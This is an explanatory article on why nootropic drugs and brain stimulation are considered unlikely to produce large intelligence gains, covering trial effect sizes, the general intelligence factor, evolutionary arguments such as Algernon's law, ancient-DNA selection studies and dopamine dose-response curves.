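# Why nootropics and brain stimulation are discounted as routes to large intelligence gains

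## What would count as a large gain in intelligence

Nootropics, or smart drugs, are drugs and supplements taken to improve thinking. Brain stimulation is meant to do the same by sending electric current or magnetic pulses through the skull. Researchers have tested both on healthy volunteers for decades, and students and hobbyists already use them. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence want a much larger improvement, one that would produce people far more intelligent than anyone now alive before machines surpass human ability. Nearly all of them dismiss drugs and stimulation as ways to achieve this. They make three claims, which require different kinds of evidence: that present methods have small effects, that those effects are not on general intelligence, and that no future drug or device could do better.

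The methods have little in common beyond their purpose. *Hacking the Brain* (2019), a review of the field, describes cognitive enhancement as a great variety of interventions and rejects the idea of a single enhancer of brain function as such. The main ones are these:

- Modafinil promotes wakefulness, and doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy, a disorder of excessive daytime sleepiness.
- Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and raises levels of the signaling chemicals dopamine and norepinephrine by slowing their reabsorption.
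- Amphetamine, the active ingredient of Adderall, is another ADHD drug and makes neurons release more dopamine and norepinephrine.
- Supplements are a loose group of products on open sale, among them creatine, caffeine pills and extracts of the lion's mane mushroom.
- Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp.
- Transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) uses a weak current that swings back and forth at a chosen frequency, often one at which the brain itself oscillates.
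- Transcranial random noise stimulation (tRNS) uses a weak current that fluctuates at random.
- Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head, whose magnetic pulses induce currents strong enough to make the neurons under it fire.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* that nobody knows exactly how the three prescription drugs improve cognition when they do. Violante and Okyere (2024) make a similar complaint about devices in *Can neurotechnology revolutionize cognitive enhancement?* They expect no wave of innovation until neuroscientists understand brain function at a more fundamental level.

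### How much smarter, and why

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. The strategists fear that companies will build one before anybody solves the alignment problem, which is how to give it goals compatible with human survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider making humans smarter as a remedy in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to their book, If Anyone Builds It. They think the problem is solvable in principle but far beyond present researchers, who cannot reliably tell a working solution from one that only looks right. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might be able to, and would also have ordinary human motives. Such people would still need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development halted first. According to Mother Jones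 (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that AGI allows no second attempt, so researchers cannot substitute trial and error for theory, and theory takes brainpower. He grants that some of the new geniuses might build AGI themselves.

The strategists measure gains in intelligence on the IQ scale. An IQ score summarizes performance on a set of mental tests, scaled so that the population average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is 15 points. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, wants many people who are 7 SDs above the mean. About one person in 10^9 is at least 6 SDs above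 the mean, and about one in 10^12 is at least 7. A world of eight billion people should contain about eight people at 6 SDs or higher, and has a roughly 1 percent chance of containing anyone at 7.

Seven SDs above the mean is nominally an IQ of 205. No ordinary test measures that high, because test makers calibrate their scales on samples of thousands of people, not trillions. The number describes how rare such a person would be on an idealized bell curve. Benson-Tilsen treats IQ as a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability. He stops at 7 SDs because each further change to the process that makes a human being adds risk.

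Benson-Tilsen also divides methods by the size of the gain they could give, with cutoffs he calls arbitrary. Weak amplification adds less than 1 SD of general intelligence, or under 15 IQ points. Medium amplification adds 1 to 2.5 SDs, or 15 to 37.5 points, and strong amplification adds more than that. Even a strong method can fall well short of the 7-SD goal, which is an IQ of 205. A gain of 3 SDs takes an average person to 145, and someone would need to start at 160 to reach 205.

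The bands matter because extreme ability is so rare that moderate gains do little to increase the number of people who have it. In an example from Benson-Tilsen, suppose that one person in ten, chosen without regard to ability, gains half an SD. A user then needs a natural IQ of only 152.5 to reach 160, and about seven times as many people clear 152.5 as clear 160. Across the whole population, IQs of 160 and above become about 1.6 times as common. Suppose instead that one person in a hundred gains 3 SDs. Every user with a natural IQ of 115 or more now reaches 160, so such scores become some 5,000 times as common among users and about fifty times as common overall, with a tenth as many users. A method that gave everybody half an SD would still be a great public benefit, as Benson-Tilsen says. But these calculations assume that the method works as well on people at the top as on everyone else,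 which is a large assumption for a drug.

### From effect sizes to IQ points

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists extract a common factor from this pattern, which they call general intelligence, or g, and a broad IQ score is an estimate of it. On a typical test, g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people. Narrower abilities and measurement error account for the rest. The causes of the pattern are poorly understood, which is one reason it is hard to design a drug that acts on g.

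Trials of drugs and stimulation seldom report IQ. They report an effect size, which for a trial with a treated group and a placebo group is

effect size = (mean of treated group − mean of placebo group) ÷ pooled SD of the scores.

Researchers call this quantity a standardized mean difference (SMD) or, with a small correction, Hedges' g, which is unrelated to the g that stands for general intelligence. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. A placebo is an inert pill that looks like the drug. Stimulation studies instead use a sham, an imitation treatment in which, for example, the device delivers enough current to make the skin tingle and then switches off. These controls are needed because volunteers who expect to do better may do so for that reason alone.

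A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many trials into one weighted average. Positive results are published more often than null ones, and this publication bias inflates the average. Roberts and colleagues looked for it with Egger's test, which checks whether small trials show larger effects than big ones, as they would if small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They found no significant sign of bias for modafinil or methylphenidate. This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the analysis had to leave out 22 published papers that lacked usable data, and many of those reported no effect. Roberts and colleagues suspect that some of their averages are too high.

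Their average for modafinil in healthy, rested adults was 0.12. If the outcome had been a full IQ test taken by a representative sample, the conversion would be simple:

0.12 × 15 = 1.8 IQ points.

A gain of 1.8 IQ points would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The uncertainty range is 0.02 to 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.3 to about 3 points, so even the high end is well within the weak band. Someone with an IQ of 160 would need 45 more points, 25 times the estimated gain, to reach Benson-Tilsen's goal.

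### Why a better score may not be higher intelligence

Studies usually don't use an IQ test to measure the outcome. In the analysis by Roberts and colleagues, each effect size comes from a single laboratory task, such as the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Researchers may measure reaction time or count errors, and they test people a few hours after one dose.

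What a gain on one task implies about g depends on what caused the gain. Suppose g explains 45 percent of the variance in scores on a task. The task's correlation with g is then the square root of 0.45, about 0.67, so a rise of 1 SD in g should raise the task score by 0.67 SD. If a drug raised the task score by 0.12 SD entirely through g, then g rose by 0.12 ÷ 0.67 = 0.18 SD, or 2.7 IQ points, which is more than the simple conversion gives. If the drug only sped up responses or steadied attention, g may not have risen at all. A battery of dissimilar tasks can distinguish these cases better than a single task, at least roughly, because a rise in g should raise scores on all the tasks, with the largest gains on those that depend most on g.

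Effect sizes can also overstate a gain because they are measured against the spread of scores among the trial's participants. If the participants are all students at one university, their scores probably vary less than the general population's, and a gain of 0.12 of their SD is then worth less than 1.8 points even on a real IQ test.

Practice is a larger source of error. People score an average of 0.37 to 0.42 SD higher the second time they take a cognitive test if the form is identical, and 0.22 to 0.23 SD higher if it is an alternate form, according to the meta-analyses collected in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of methods for generating test questions by computer. On the IQ scale that is about 6 points and a little over 3, or roughly two to three times modafinil's average effect. The gains remain notable after several years, and they grow with further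 retests until they level off. A trial can cancel them with a placebo group or by randomizing the order of drug and placebo. Someone at home who takes a test, starts a supplement and retakes the test can't separate the supplement's effect from the effect of practice.

*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* gives three standard explanations for why scores improve with practice: the ability itself may have grown, irrelevant influences such as nervousness on a first attempt may have weakened, or the person may have learned skills specific to the test. The same three explanations could apply when a score rises after someone takes a pill.

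Even with much bigger interventions than a pill, it is hard to tell whether g has risen or only scores on particular tests. Schooling raises IQ scores, but Ritchie and colleagues' *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), which followed a large sample from childhood to old age and controlled for earlier intelligence, linked education to gains on particular subtests and not to g. Psychologists have a similar argument over the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores from one generation to the next. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) recounts that some call the rise "hollow" because the gains differ from one kind of test to another, while others reply that uneven gains are to be expected if better living conditions have let people specialize. Decades of data on whole generations haven't settled that dispute, so a few hours of testing on a few dozen volunteers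 will rarely settle whether a drug has changed g.

Alertness and effort can raise a score too. People make fewer mistakes when they are more awake, and they stick at a dull task longer if they find it interesting. *Enhancement stimulants* considers whether the benefits people perceive from stimulants are partly motivational, after its authors failed to find a benefit from Adderall across many measures of cognition. Extra effort is useful, and may add up to a great deal over a working year, but it doesn't enable a person to grasp more difficult ideas.

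### Four things an intervention can do

Some interventions, such as removing lead from a child's surroundings or treating ADHD, repair a deficit. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* distinguishes this compensation from enhancement, which concerns healthy people. Repairs can be large and cheap, but they offer no further gain once the deficit is gone. When Benson-Tilsen argued for amplification in *New cause area* (2026), a commenter answered that a charity working against lead exposure could raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be fantastic, but that the same lead can be removed only once.

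An intervention may restore a tired person to normal. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports, from an earlier review, that modafinil improves vigilance, memory and executive functions (planning and self-control) considerably more in sleep-deprived people than in rested ones. But repeated doses did not stop performance from declining over a long period without sleep. A trial that mixes tired and rested volunteers will make the drug look like a better enhancer than it is.

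An intervention may improve one faculty, such as recall or sustained attention, in a rested, healthy person. This is enhancement in the strict sense, which *Pills or Push-Ups?* defines as improving mental functioning beyond what good health requires. A student who remembers more of a textbook the night before an exam has really benefited, but may be no better at handling an unfamiliar proof.

An intervention may instead raise the ceiling, the hardest thing that a rested, healthy and already able person can understand or invent. The case for smarter humans before AGI depends on this kind of gain. In his overview, Benson-Tilsen guesses that TMS would not supply it. He writes that TMS might remove inhibitions or get the brain out of an unhelpful state, but people already reach their peak some of the time, so removing obstacles gives them more good days without making their best days better.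 His argument rests on plausibility, and he hedges it with "probably". It also leaves open how much a scientist could do with 300 good days a year instead of 50, which might be a lot on problems that yield to persistence. Extra good days would help less with a problem that no living person could solve on any day, which is how he and Yudkowsky describe alignment.

A trial that could detect a higher ceiling would need rested volunteers who already score near the top, a blinded placebo or sham stimulation, and alternate test forms. It would also need several different kinds of tests, hard enough that few of the volunteers come close to full marks. Most ordinary laboratory tasks are too easy for this. An able person already makes few errors on the Stroop test, and an experimenter who sees them answer 20 milliseconds faster learns very little about the hardest proof they could follow.

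## Evolutionary arguments that easy gains should be rare

Some people think they can guess the result of such a trial in advance. If a simple change in brain chemistry made people much more intelligent and did no harm, they argue, a mutation would have produced the same change long ago and natural selection would have spread it to everyone. According to JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, this is a frequent reply to anyone who proposes cognitive enhancement as a cause for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The argument has four premises:

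1. Greater intelligence helped our ancestors leave more descendants.
2. Mutations could have produced any simple change in the brain that a drug or device produces.
3. Natural selection has had time to spread any such mutation that brought a large benefit.
4. Whatever made a change costly for our ancestors makes it costly for people today.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that our species already has every simple change that greatly raises intelligence without harming survival or reproduction. Any simple change that we lack must then do little for intelligence or cause some such harm. Given Premise 4, this claim about the past is also a reason for caution about present-day drugs and devices.

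### Algernon's law

The best-known version comes from Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law* (1996): "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which surgery makes first the mouse and then a man temporarily brilliant. Yudkowsky reasoned that the human brain grew enormously so recently in evolutionary terms that its mechanisms have not had time to become interdependent in ways that block further improvement. If a single mutation could still greatly increase intelligence, it should already have spread, unless it did harm elsewhere. Further evolution seemed likely to produce at most a slow rise in average IQ.

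Yudkowsky thought people could design around the law, as engineers do with Murphy's law, and his essay is a guide to enhancing intelligence by neurosurgery. He accepted the tradeoff in his own plan. A surgeon would implant a stimulator in an emotional center of a child's brain and leave it running, so that the abilities linked to that emotion would take over neurons from other abilities. He had no experiments testing the plan, and his main example of a person with such a tradeoff was himself.

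He later distanced himself from the essay, attributing an early formulation of the law to "an even stranger phase" of a wild and reckless youth. His later version covers only genetically easy changes, meaning those a mutation could readily produce. That claim is much safer, but it can't be applied to a drug until someone shows that a mutation could have had the same effect.

In a message to a mailing list, *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (1997), Yudkowsky described three ways in which higher intelligence might have reduced a person's number of descendants. The neighbors might lynch a genius, or the genius might decide that some things matter more than having children. Higher intelligence might run into a physical limit, such as the width of the mother's hips or the food supply. Or it might come at the expense of other mental abilities, the possibility he cared about most. He worried that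 somebody would run a wire into their frontal cortex, turn on the current and expect to become a superman.

He backed up the point about mental abilities with some arithmetic. Suppose that an ability works by searching through a tree of possibilities, as a chess program does, and that each node of the tree takes one neuron. With *b* branches at every step and a search *d* steps deep, the number of neurons is about

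neurons = b^d.

If there are two branches at every step, a search ten steps deep takes 2^10, or about 1,000, neurons. Doubling the neurons adds only an eleventh step, or 10 percent more depth, and takes 1,000 neurons from some other ability. A brain that favors one ability too heavily could therefore be worse overall. But nobody knows how closely human thought resembles such a search, or how much harder a problem people could solve by seeing one step further.

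Yudkowsky also listed some nootropics that might get around the law, including transplanted neurons, a drug that insulates more nerve fibers so that they carry signals faster, a drug that makes an adult brain as adaptable as a child's, and a stimulant that lets programmers work 16-hour days for years without burning out. Only the stimulant resembles anything now on sale, and it would let users think for more hours without improving their thinking.

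### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, then colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the argument into a test for individual proposals. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if an intervention would be an enhancement, we have not already evolved to be that way. They published a revised version with van der Merwe, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). Both versions accept three kinds of answer.

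One answer is that the tradeoffs have changed. Our ancestors were hunter-gatherers who were often short of food, and a change that would have starved them may be harmless to someone with plenty to eat. This answer rejects premise 4, that what was a disadvantage then is still one now. Sometimes a user can compensate for the disadvantage directly. *What is Algernon's Law?*, an undated critique of the law, gives the example of the racetams, a family of synthetic nootropics. It claims that they use up the body's choline, a nutrient that anyone can buy as a supplement.

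Another answer is value discordance, which means that people want things natural selection does not favor. The clearest case is contraception, which many people want because it reduces the number of descendants they leave. Value discordance is also a reason to reject premise 4, because something that reduces reproduction need not be bad for the person.

The remaining answer is that evolution could not have produced the change, which denies premise 2 or premise 3. Some changes are beyond what biology can build, such as a titanium skeleton. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a big one would help. People might be better off without an appendix, for example, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection may be unable to remove it gradually. Other useful mutations are still spreading. The mutations that let adults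 keep digesting milk sugar became common only in the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, so only about 35 percent of the world's adults have this ability, though the rest can take a pill containing the missing enzyme.

### Four enhancements put to the challenge

The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or 400 calories a day in somebody who burns 2,000. A drug that increased mental energy by raising the brain's consumption by half would require another 200 calories a day, the equivalent of two bananas. Over a hungry season, needing that much more food could have killed a hunter-gatherer, but today it is trivial. Because the tradeoff has changed, the evolutionary argument does not rule out such a drug, though it still might not work. Bostrom and Sandberg cite experiments in which extra glucose improved performance on demanding tasks, but these do not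 establish that fuel limits how hard a problem a well-fed person can solve.

**Modafinil and less sleep.** Sleep saves energy, but it also has other functions, which scientists understand poorly and which may matter as much now as they ever did. If saving energy were its only function, plentiful food would make short nights safe, and a drug that permitted them would overcome the evolutionary objection as easily as the calorie-burning drug. Because of the other functions, Bostrom and colleagues leave the case open and advise caution, though long experience with a drug could still show that it is safe. Their argument is about the effects of sleeping less, so it has no bearing on whether modafinil helps someone who is already rested.

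Drugs such as methylphenidate and amphetamine narrow attention, which helps in office work but could have been dangerous for a hunter-gatherer, who might have missed a leopard while absorbed in a task. This change in demands can explain why evolution did not already give us the narrower focus these drugs provide. Bostrom and colleagues describe a tradeoff, however, in which the drugs reduce the relaxed, wandering thought that stays aware of its surroundings, and a scientist looking for a new idea may need that kind of thought. Such a drug changes the kind of thinking a person does best, and may not raise general intelligence.

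**An electrode or a computer in the brain.** The evolutionary argument applies to some brain implants but has little force against others. Neurons cannot evolve into silicon chips, so the argument would have little force against a device that performed useful calculations beyond the reach of living tissue. Bostrom and colleagues add the condition that evolution must have been unable to produce the effect, not merely the particular means. Many electrodes fail this condition. If an electrode only makes the neurons in some region fire more readily, a mutation could have done the same, and the electrode's designers still have to explain why people with more excitable neurons in that region did not take over the population.

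A drug that passes the challenge can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as not reaching its target or damaging the liver. Appetite suppressants are an example. People evolved to crave calories when food was scarce, so a drug that reduces the craving passes easily. Yet Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2021 that attempts to find one had met with little success despite heavy investment. Semaglutide and similar drugs have since done much better. Passing the challenge had correctly implied that an effective drug was possible, but for decades this did not help researchers find one.

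Failing the challenge is also weak evidence against a proposal. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that evolved organisms are often far from optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the challenge does not depend on organisms being optimal, and that if a proposal passes even when we overrate natural selection, we can be more confident in it. Overrating selection does cause more false alarms, in which good proposals fail the challenge. A doctor deciding whether to give a healthy person a strange new drug can tolerate false alarms, but they are a more serious problem for someone using the argument to dismiss a whole field of research, who could wrongly reject promising work.

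### Tradeoffs within the mind

The challenge is to identify an enhancement's hidden drawback, with no indication of where to look. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, is about a 2011 article by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, who looked within the mind itself. They distinguish two kinds of tradeoff: a person can have too much of an ability for the task at hand, and a gain in one ability can cause a loss in another.

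Attention is their main example of too much of an ability. Most work involves deciding when to persist with one thing and when to move on. Say that the payoff from staying with an idea for *t* seconds is F(t), with diminishing returns, and that it takes T seconds to switch to another idea. The payoff per second is then

F(t) ÷ (t + T).

Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and a switching time of 5 seconds, which makes the best time to stay about 2.9 seconds. If a drug doubles everyone's persistence, a distractible person who used to give up after 1 second stays for 2 and gets a third more done. But a person who was already at the best value stays for 5.8 seconds on the same drug and gets 14 percent less done.

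This pattern is called baseline dependence, and Hills and Hertwig cite experiments in which it seemed to appear with modafinil and amphetamine. That makes attention the best supported of their examples. But if experimenters divide volunteers into good and poor performers by their score on a single test, some of the poor performers were just having a bad day and will improve next time with or without the drug. The model also assumes a fixed best value, but the best value differs between real tasks. Someone who takes a stimulant only for proofreading can gain from it there and avoid the loss elsewhere.

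Their evidence that one ability grows at the expense of another is more mixed:

- Solomon Shereshevsky, a patient of the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria, had an apparently limitless memory and complained that he could not remember faces, because their expressions kept changing. He was one man, and an extraordinary one.
- People with post-traumatic stress disorder cannot stop remembering a terrible event. Hills uses this to argue that forgetting is useful, but it involves one intrusive memory and tells us little about people whose memory is better in general.
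- In laboratory tests, people with a large working memory, the capacity to hold and use information in mind for a few seconds, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are supposed to ignore. These are proper group comparisons, but the cost is slight, and it may only be what good concentration looks like from the outside.
- Savants combine a spectacular skill with poor performance in other areas. They show that the two can go together, and leave open whether the deficit is the price of the skill.
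- Ashkenazi Jews have a higher average IQ than the general European population and also higher rates of some inherited diseases, such as Tay-Sachs and Gaucher disease. Hills and Hertwig follow a 2006 study that attributed both to selection for intelligence. In 2008 Bostrom and Sandberg called the evidence for this indirect and circumstantial, and noted that it would take an IQ advantage among carriers of the disease genes to bear it out. Their 2021 revision leaves the example out. The genes could also have become common by chance, when the ancestral population was small.

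Hills and Hertwig also have a general reason to expect losses to exceed gains. Suppose that two abilities share a resource, that both have diminishing returns, and that selection has found the best division between them. Moving some of the resource from ability B to ability A then adds less to A than it takes from B. But the net loss from a small shift is tiny, because overall performance changes little near a smooth optimum. The loss grows roughly with the square of the shift. A drug could therefore favor one kind of work slightly with almost no overall loss, though a large shift would reduce overall performance substantially.

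Hills concludes from these tradeoffs that a "supermind", better across the board, will probably never exist, but this goes too far. If mental abilities mostly competed for the same resources, people who did well on one kind of test would tend to do badly on others. Instead they tend to do well on the others too, which is the pattern behind *g*. Tradeoffs may explain why a given drug disappoints, but they don't explain well why one healthy person is more intelligent than another.

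### Iodine, coffee and synthetic drugs

In reply to the evolutionary argument, JanBrauner says that iodine supplements seem to have worked very well, and so does coffee. Iodine is a problem for premise 2, that a mutation could have made the same change. The body cannot make a chemical element, so no mutation can supply iodine to people whose soil and food lack it. Something as simple as adding iodine to salt can produce a large gain, but it does so by repairing a deficit, and Algernon's law was about raising intelligence above its healthy level. The example is more useful as a reminder that healthy-looking people may have other deficits that nobody has identified.

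Coffee does improve mental performance for many people, but only modestly and temporarily, and large doses cause anxiety and unsteady hands. The law covers only major enhancements, so coffee is a counterexample only to the careless version of the argument, in which no simple change in brain chemistry can improve mental performance at all.

A broader objection to premise 2 is that natural selection never tested most of the chemicals in a modern pharmacy, because mutation never produced them. Genes encode proteins, and chemists can make molecules that no protein could assemble, so a change that is easy for a chemist to make may be practically impossible for a genome.

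This objection is weaker than it looks for the drugs that people take now. Bostrom and colleagues argue that what matters for implants is whether evolution could have produced the same effect, and the same test applies to drugs. Methylphenidate is a new molecule, but it slows the reabsorption of signaling chemicals by blocking proteins that the body makes. A mutation that left people with fewer of these proteins should have a similar result, so evolution could have produced much of the drug's effect.

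A pill differs from a mutation in its timing. A mutation that reduces reabsorption acts continuously from before birth, in every tissue that uses the gene. A person can take a pill in the morning for a particular task and be free of its effects by evening. Bostrom and Sandberg make a related point about the immune system, where doctors use information that the body lacks to override its normal response, for example by suppressing immunity in transplant recipients. Similarly, a change that would be harmful as a permanent trait might be useful for an afternoon. The evolutionary argument therefore has a real gap, because it does not rule out temporary gains, although these would help more with an examination than with a career.

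The evolutionary argument also doesn't rule out gains from combinations of changes. Yudkowsky pointed out in 1996 that engineers could combine changes that are each harmful alone but beneficial together, which evolution would need eons to assemble. A drug regimen that adjusted a dozen systems at once might produce a gain that selection could never reach by small steps. But such a regimen wouldn't be a simple change, and finding the right dozen adjustments without a good theory of the brain would take an enormous amount of trial and error.

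### Slow selection and ancient DNA

Premise 3, that selection has had enough time, depends on how large the benefit is. Bostrom and Sandberg consider a mutation that starts in 0.01 percent of the population. If it raises the number of surviving descendants by 0.1 percent, it needs 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. That is about as long as our species has existed. If the advantage is 10 percent, the mutation needs only 92 generations, or 2,300 years. (They describe the mutation as recessive, but the figures fit one that helps people who have a single copy. A recessive mutation, which helps only those with two, would take far longer.)

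Beneficial mutations can also be lost by chance. J. B. S. Haldane showed that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of escaping early extinction. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, about 499 out of 500 such mutations disappear because their first few carriers happen to leave no descendants who inherit them.

So there could easily be mutations that improve intelligence slightly, have no drawbacks, and have not had time to spread. This is harder to believe of mutations that improve it greatly, unless great intelligence was of little use to our ancestors. Premise 1 could fail in that way, since a mind suited to algebra may not have helped a hunter-gatherer have many more children. *What is Algernon's Law?* treats the negative correlation between IQ and fertility as enough to settle the matter, but that correlation comes from modern societies, where contraception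 and long schooling affect who has children, so it tells us little about the Stone Age.

Ancient DNA now allows a more direct test of whether selection was still under way in recent human history. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern ones. The main difficulty is that migration also changes how common thousands of gene variants are, as one population replaces or mixes with another. The researchers therefore predicted each variant's frequency from how closely the people were related to one another, then tested whether adding the date at which they lived improved the prediction. They found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection, compared with 21 in the largest previous count,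 from 2024.

They also looked at polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 SD per 10,000 years, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 SD, and the score for household income by 1.12 SD. These scores capture only part of the variation in the traits, so a rise of 0.74 SD in the score does not translate into 11 IQ points. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago.

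The statistical evidence that something was selected is good. For schooling, the trend held up when Akbari and colleagues used variant effects estimated in East Asians, whose population history cannot create a false trend in Europe. It also appeared, more weakly, with effects estimated from comparisons within families. It is much less clear which traits were selected. Intelligence tests and household incomes did not exist in the Neolithic, so selection could not have acted on them directly. Many of the variants also lower body fat and other risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the genetic score for intelligence as a side effect. Variants associated with brain volume showed no trend.

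If the trend reflects selection on mental ability, premise 3 is false as a general rule. Helpful variants were still spreading a few thousand years ago, so the brain had not reached a settled optimum. But the way they spread supports the rest of the argument. The researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome from the analysis before the trends in the three scores disappeared. The variants under strong selection were concentrated in blood and immune traits, with no clear excess in behavioral or psychiatric traits. Akbari and colleagues think that selection on the brain was spread over so many variants that most had too small an effect to detect individually. A single mutation that made its carriers far more intelligent at no cost should have stood out in such a scan. The absence of one is only moderately strong evidence that easy gains are rare, because such a mutation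 could be possible but never have occurred.

### Many small faults

If large free improvements are so scarce, it is odd that some people are so much more intelligent than others. One explanation is mutation-selection balance. Every child is born with several dozen new mutations. A few of them do slight harm, and selection removes harmful variants only slowly, so everyone carries a large stock of them. For a variant that does harm in a single copy, the frequency settles at about

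frequency = mutation rate ÷ harm to reproduction.

If a harmful mutation arises once in a million copies of a gene and reduces its carriers' offspring by 0.1 percent, its frequency settles at one copy in a thousand. Many thousands of such variants, most of them rare, could together account for large differences between people. On this view, a very intelligent person has an ordinary human brain with fewer faults.

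If mutation keeps introducing faults as fast as selection removes them, then every genome has room for a great many improvements with no hidden drawback, each replacing a worse version of a gene with a better one. This would contradict the evolutionary argument's assumption that any beneficial change we lack must have such a drawback.

Large gains are difficult because they require many replacements. As a simplified example, suppose that 1,000 variants with equal effects account for all the differences in intelligence, and that the better and worse versions are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the average person has 1,000 better copies out of 2,000. One standard deviation (SD) is the square root of 2 × 1,000 × ½ × ½, or about 22 copies. A person 3 SDs above the mean therefore has about 67 more of the better copies than average. None of these replacements involves a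 tradeoff, and none would have a noticeable effect alone.

It is uncertain how much of the real variation works this way. Akbari and colleagues note that brain traits involve more places in the genome than blood and immune traits do, and that each place has a smaller effect on average. Mutation-selection balance would produce this pattern, but so would stabilizing selection, which favors an intermediate level of a trait. If intermediate intelligence was best for our ancestors, tradeoffs may again help explain why intelligence isn't higher.

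Mutation-selection balance is mostly a reason to doubt that drugs can produce large gains in intelligence. A drug usually acts on one or a few kinds of protein, so it cannot correct hundreds of harmful mutations scattered across the genome. If many of those mutations did their damage through a shared process, such as the supply of energy to neurons, a drug that improved that process could compensate for many of them at once. Evolutionary theory does not rule out such a drug, but it would not compensate for mutations that act in other ways.

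### How much the argument rules out

The evolutionary argument is strongest against changes that are simple, large and without drawbacks. Suppose a company claims its pill adds 15 IQ points to healthy, well-fed, rested people, with no side effects, by adjusting the level of one signaling chemical. Mutations can adjust that level too, and one with so large a benefit would have spread in only a few thousand years if intelligence mattered much to reproduction. The claim therefore deserves heavy skepticism before anyone has seen the data.

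Relaxing any one of the conditions should weaken the skepticism. A drug that adds two points could easily have an effect too small for selection to have acted on. Evolution may have been unable to produce a particular combination of many changes, or a computer that calculates things neurons cannot. The argument gives no positive support to any of these, so Bostrom and colleagues offer their challenge as a way to set expectations before a trial, not as a substitute for one.

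People who want smarter humans before AGI have the least need for a gain without drawbacks. They need a large gain, and many of them would accept drawbacks to get it. In 1997 Yudkowsky asked members of his mailing list whether they would give up some other mental abilities to become the world's greatest software designer, if the future depended on someone having that ability. A drug that made its users infertile, or unable to follow a novel, would be fully consistent with Algernon's law, and a few hundred volunteers might still take it.

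## Controlled trials of modafinil, methylphenidate and other drugs

The evolutionary argument does not rule out drugs whose benefits are small, temporary or accompanied by drawbacks. Researchers have looked for such benefits in dozens of placebo-controlled trials with rested, healthy adults, most of them in their twenties. The average gain from a dose of a stimulant is about 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and the clearest gains are in memory for word lists. In the few trials with harder problems, people on stimulants worked longer but did not reliably do better.

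### How the drugs act

Methylphenidate slows the reabsorption of dopamine and norepinephrine by blocking transporters, the proteins that carry them back into the neurons that released them. It blocks the dopamine transporter more strongly than the norepinephrine transporter. Amphetamine also blocks these transporters, and it increases the release of both chemicals.

Modafinil's effects are harder to explain. It blocks the dopamine transporter only weakly. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) report in *Not so smart?* that it also affects the norepinephrine transporter, raises levels of the excitatory chemical glutamate in some parts of the brain and lowers the inhibitory chemical GABA in others. It also increases histamine and orexin, which help keep people awake.

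Working memory seems to be best at a middle level of dopamine, so more dopamine helps only up to a point. Much of the evidence comes from rats. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* describes an experiment in which Zahrt and colleagues activated one type of dopamine receptor in rats' prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for working memory. The more of the activating chemical they infused, the worse the rats did in a maze where they had to remember which way they had turned last time. Blocking the same receptor throughout the body also impaired rats, but when other researchers blocked it only in the prefrontal cortex, rats did a nearly identical task normally. The harm from too much dopamine in that region is therefore better established than the harm from too little.

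A simple formula shows what the curve implies for doses:

performance = peak − k × (dopamine level − best level)²

Suppose that a person's dopamine is 10 units below the best level, which lowers their performance by 100*k*. A dose that adds 5 units reduces this loss to 25*k*, recovering three-quarters of it. Doubling the dose brings them to the best level but increases the benefit by only a third. Doubling it again puts them 10 units too high, and they perform no better than without the drug. For someone only 2 units below the best level, even the smallest dose makes performance worse, because it puts them 3 units above it.

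The formula therefore predicts baseline dependence, as Hills and Hertwig's model of attention did. It also implies that a drug which only changes the dopamine level can bring people to the peak of their own curve but cannot raise that peak.

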